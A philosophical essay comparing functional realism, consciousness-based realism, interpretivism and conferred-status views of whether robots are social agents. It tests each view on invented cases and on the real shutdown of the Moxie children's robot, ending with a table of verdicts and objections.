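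A functional realist asks why the empty robot backed up. It had a map with the other robot on it, a destination and a route, and it changed its route because of a message about the other's load. It therefore took account of another agent, so the functional realist answers with a modest yes. If a central computer had given each robot a time slot, the answer would be no, because neither robot would have represented the other. A realist about consciousness accepts this account of how the robots work but sees no sign that either feels anything, so she answers no.

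An interpretivist asks what someone who saw the whole scene could say about it. The explanation "It gave way because the vaccines were urgent" would let them predict a good deal, for instance that the empty robot would have gone first if it had been carrying the vaccines. Calling the robot polite would go too far, but giving way for a reason is enough for the interpretivist to answer again with a qualified yes.

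On the conferred-status view, the answer is no, because nobody takes the robot to count as a participant. The view requires an actual practice of treating such robots as participants, but nobody has to be present to observe them. A banknote in a locked safe is still money at night because people have a practice of accepting notes like it. Similarly, if the staff had a rule that urgent loads go first, and treated a robot that pushed in as having wronged the other, their practice would cover this doorway even when the warehouse is empty.

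For an interpretivist, a robot can have beliefs even if nobody has ever interpreted it, just as an inscription in an undiscovered cave is legible if somebody who found it could read it. For someone who believes in conferred statuses, a robot is a participant only if people actually treat it as one. Similarly, a banknote that nobody has ever accepted isn't money, however easily people could start accepting it.

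This difference is harder to notice when people are around, because they supply the ascriptions. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) describes Digit 5, a work robot that ducks down when it meets people. Pearl writes that this looks like deep respect for humanity, though it may not be. People may also begin to wonder what they owe a robot in return. In WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, a presenter asks whether a man who wants coffee has to respect that a robot was in line before him. If customers generally came to agree that he did, the robot would have a place in the queue much as a person does.

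Machines also exchange much richer messages than the ones at the doorway. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported, in its system card for Claude Opus 4, that it had let two copies of the model talk to each other with no person taking part. In nearly all of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. The transcripts give an interpretivist plenty of text to interpret. A functional realist will want evidence that each copy represented the other as a separate speaker and wasn't just continuing a text with two voices. For a realist about consciousness, the topic is little evidence either way, because the model had learned from a great deal of human writing about it. Researchers read the transcripts afterwards, but they could do that without accepting the copies as participants or holding them to what they said.

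### A hidden operator

In a Wizard of Oz study, a participant meets a robot that seems to act on its own, while a hidden operator watches, chooses its remarks and steers it. The method is named after the wizard in *The Wizard of Oz*, who turns out to be an ordinary man working machinery out of sight. The operator usually follows written rules so that every participant meets much the same robot, and the researchers normally explain the deception afterwards. They can use this method to study how people would respond to abilities that engineers have not yet built into a robot, such as following a rambling conversation.

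Suppose two robots of the same model work at the hospital's reception desk on alternate days. One runs on its own software. A student in the next room secretly controls the other so well that nobody notices a difference.

A functional realist judges both robots by their internal states. On this view, the robot with its own software is a social agent because it contains states that record who is at the desk and what they want. The steered robot is not, because it contains little more than a receiver and some motors, and the beliefs about the visitors are in the student's head. A realist about consciousness counts neither robot as a social agent, but she will add that when the student is working, an anxious visitor is dealing with somebody who can feel sorry for him.

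Interpretivists can distinguish the two robots without opening either, even though the robots seem to behave alike. A thing's behaviour includes how it responds to whatever reaches it, and radio signals reach the steered robot. "It follows the signals" predicts all of that robot's movements and is far shorter than any list of beliefs about visitors. No such description fits the other robot, so the interpretivist can attribute beliefs to it and not to the steered one. The visitors can't detect the signals, but on Dennett's account, whether a robot has beliefs doesn't depend on what a particular observer happens to know.

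She does have to say where a robot ends, because we could treat any robot's computer as its operator. The boundary is easy to draw if the computer is inside the robot, but many robots depend on software in a distant data centre. She could reply that the software and the robot's body form one system whose behaviour makes sense as a whole, whereas the student has beliefs and plans of her own that have nothing to do with the reception desk.

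If the staff accept both robots as receptionists, both have that status, just as a member of parliament who always votes as her party tells her is still a member. If the staff discover that a student is steering one of the robots, they may withdraw its status. Until then it counts as a participant, unless they accepted it only on condition that it worked by itself.

Robots in actual use can't always be classed simply as puppets or agents. The Independent's *Not ready for robots in homes?* describes a January 2026 demonstration of Sprout, a small humanoid made by Fauna Robotics. Employees and a reporter openly piloted it with a video game controller, a phone application and a virtual-reality headset. But Sprout could also navigate the office well enough to go on a planned mission, such as checking what was in the break room refrigerator. A functional realist could reasonably call it a puppet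 while someone was piloting it and an agent while it was on a mission.

### A capable robot that everyone uses as a tool

Suppose a warehouse robot meets every condition realists have proposed: it has beliefs and intentions, understands norms, has something to lose and can feel pain. The staff treat it as a forklift and have turned off its speaker because it kept asking questions.

Both kinds of realist say that the robot is a social agent because it *can* take part in social interaction. A woman alone on an island is still a social agent, and this robot is in a similar position because nobody in its building interacts with it socially.

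An interpretivist will agree if the robot's behaviour gives her enough to interpret. For example, it might take the heaviest boxes before a colleague with a bad back gets to them. If the staff bolted it to the floor and disconnected its motors, there would be no behaviour to interpret, and she would have to appeal to what it would do if they freed it. This is reasonable, but it moves her closer to functional realism, because the robot's internal states make it true that it would do those things.

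On the conferred-status view, the robot isn't a participant in this warehouse, because nobody there accepts its commitments, asks for its reasons or thinks it can be wronged.

People are rarely consistent in how they treat robots that talk to them. In The Indian Express' *To stay in her home, she let in an AI robot*, firefighters bring a companion robot called ElliQ to Jan Worrell, who is 85 and lives alone. When one of them says Worrell will love "her", Worrell corrects him: "It", "Not her". Yet in the first few days, when ElliQ offers her a joke, she answers, "No. But thank you." One polite reply doesn't amount to a practice, but it shows that we can't tell from a person's choice of pronoun whether she treats a robot as a tool.

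### A simple robot with a devoted friend

Our last invented robot is a knitted owl with a microphone and forty recorded sentences. Whenever someone says its name, it plays the next sentence on the list. A girl has talked to it every night for two years, and her family gives it a place at the table and a turn in board games.

A functional realist says no because nothing in the owl represents the girl. There is also no reason to think the owl feels anything. The interpretivist says no because "it plays the next sentence when it hears its name" already predicts everything the owl does. But someone who believes in conferred statuses can say yes, at least within the family, if the family treats skipping the owl's turn as a wrong to the owl.

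Moxie is a real example of such an attachment, though it was much more complex than the owl. The American company Embodied made this small blue robot for children aged five to ten. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024), it cost $799, told jokes, played games and held open-ended conversations. Heise's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* reports that it used a large language model and had a long-term memory for people, places and things. Inc. Russia describes Xander, a ten-year-old New Yorker, telling his Moxie about Minecraft. If the robot stored that information and used it to choose what to say the next day, the record served some of the functions of a belief about him. So a functional realist can't dismiss Moxie as she can the owl.

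The sociologist Sherry Turkle makes a similar distinction. "Simulated thinking might be thinking, but simulated feeling is never feeling," she says in TRT World's *When a robot dies, are you sad?*, a report on the end of Jibo, an earlier home robot. On this view, Moxie might have known about Minecraft, but it could not have been fond of Xander. "There is nobody there who cares about you," she says of chatbots in Harvard Gazette's *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?* (2026).

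In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because an investor had withdrawn. Its *Closing FAQs* told owners that its robot Moxie couldn't work without the company's cloud services and would probably stop within days, and that they wouldn't get refunds. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026) quotes a child who wailed, "I don't want her to leave", in one of the videos that followed, and a parent who hoped for a couple of days to say goodbye.

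The robots lasted longer than the announcement suggested. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* dates the server shutdown to 30 January 2025. By then, owners who had installed an update could use OpenMoxie, a program for running the robot from a home computer. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners to follow the instructions carefully because it could no longer offer support. Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) conclude in *Rip Moxie* that parents bore the emotional, technical and communicative burdens of the shutdown.

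Moxie Robots, a company founded in 2025, acquired the rights and began reactivating old robots for a subscription. According to Inc. Russia, the company later announced that it was closing too and advised users to delete their data and switch to OpenMoxie.

The children's distress isn't enough to show that their families had given Moxie the status of a friend. Christal White, a Jibo owner interviewed by TRT World, had planned to move the robot to a spare room because it interrupted her conference calls. When she learned that its servers were closing, she said, "My heart broke." *It was Tragic* (2025) reports that people associated even an industrial robot's switch-off movement with death. We would learn more from how families treated Moxie during the months of ordinary use before the shutdown. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites a four-year study in which 18 of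 19 families kept their reading robots after the children had outgrown them, charging the robots and displaying them in places that mattered to the family. But the families may have kept them as mementos, as people keep their children's first shoes.

Friends also have duties, but there is less evidence that people thought Moxie had any. Yang and colleagues showed 72 Americans a four-minute video of children reacting to Moxie's shutdown and asked who was responsible for the children's suffering. Participants named the company most often, along with developers, marketers, parents and the government, but not the robot. We might well blame a human friend who left without warning. The study doesn't show what the families themselves expected of Moxie, since the participants only watched a video. If the families had similar views, Moxie's status entitled it to a goodbye but gave it almost no duties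 to them.

Any such status also held only within the home. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that grief for a lost robot companion "currently lacks social standing". Even two members of a household could differ, since Xander's older brother found the robot's delays annoying and it didn't work well with the way he spoke. Moxie can be a participant in one home and not elsewhere without contradiction, just as someone can be the treasurer of a chess club and of nothing else.

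The relaunch raised the question of whether the children had got the same friend back. Moxie Robots warned owners that the old data had not come with the rights, so "Moxie will NOT remember your child". A functional realist would say that any beliefs the robot had about the child were gone. An interpretivist would agree, because nothing the robot now said would make sense as the words of someone who knew the child. But a family could still welcome it back as the same friend with severe amnesia, and on the conferred-status view their decision might be enough to make it the same friend.

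### The verdicts side by side

| Is it a social agent? | Functional realism | Realism requiring consciousness | Interpretivism | Conferred status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots at the doorway | Yes, minimally | No | Yes, minimally | No, unless a practice covers them |
| Receptionist with its own software | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Receptionist with a hidden operator | No | No | No | Yes, while the staff accept it |
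| Capable robot used as a tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knitted owl | No | No | No | Yes, in the family |
| Moxie | In part | No | In part | Perhaps, in some families |

Interpretivism is an ascriptivist view, but its verdicts match functional realism's in every row of the table. Both depend on what the robot does and would do, and neither requires anyone to ascribe anything to it. Their verdicts differ for stranger machines, such as Block's, which talks sensibly by looking up stored conversations. For the robots in the table, the main disagreement is between theories that require an actual practice of ascription and theories that don't.

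We can see the same thing by changing one fact at a time. If a guard stands at the doorway to watch the robots, no verdict changes. If the staff start holding the robots to a rule about who goes first, only the conferred-status verdict changes. If engineers replace the messages with time slots from a central computer, the functional realist and the interpretivist change their verdicts, but the conferred-status verdict can stay the same because the staff can go on treating the robots as before.

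### Verdicts that are hard to accept

The capable robot in the warehouse is the worst case for the conferred-status view. The robot thinks and suffers, yet the staff can keep it from being a participant by ignoring it. A defender can reply that she is describing their practice without approving of it, as a historian can report that a society denied some people legal standing. She can also say that the staff *ought* to accept the robot, but her reason will presumably be that it thinks and suffers, which is a fact about the robot itself. Two such robots could accept each other's promises and so have a practice of their own, but this wouldn't help a robot that was alone.

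The owl is less of a problem for her. The family can easily give it a turn without believing that anything in it is listening. She only has to admit that we may not be able to infer anything about what the owl can do from its being a participant in this sense.

A functional realist has to defend the claim that two machines are social agents if they exchange a few numbers at a doorway. He can stress that he means this only in a minimal sense, or he can also require that social agents understand norms. If he requires too much, he will exclude small children. He must also say that the owl was never the girl's friend, although he can add that her affection was real and that she may have learned something from talking to it.

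A realist about consciousness has a problem with evidence. She could call the capable robot a social agent only because we stipulated that it feels pain. In a real warehouse, she might be unable to tell it from a robot that behaved the same way and felt nothing. She can reply that a fact may matter more than any other even if it is very hard to discover. The case of the student at the reception desk gives her some support, because a visitor who had told the robot about his divorce would probably be embarrassed to learn that somebody had been listening. An interpretivist can say that he is embarrassed because the student might recognise him in the canteen or tell her friends. But he might still be embarrassed if he knew that the student would never do either.
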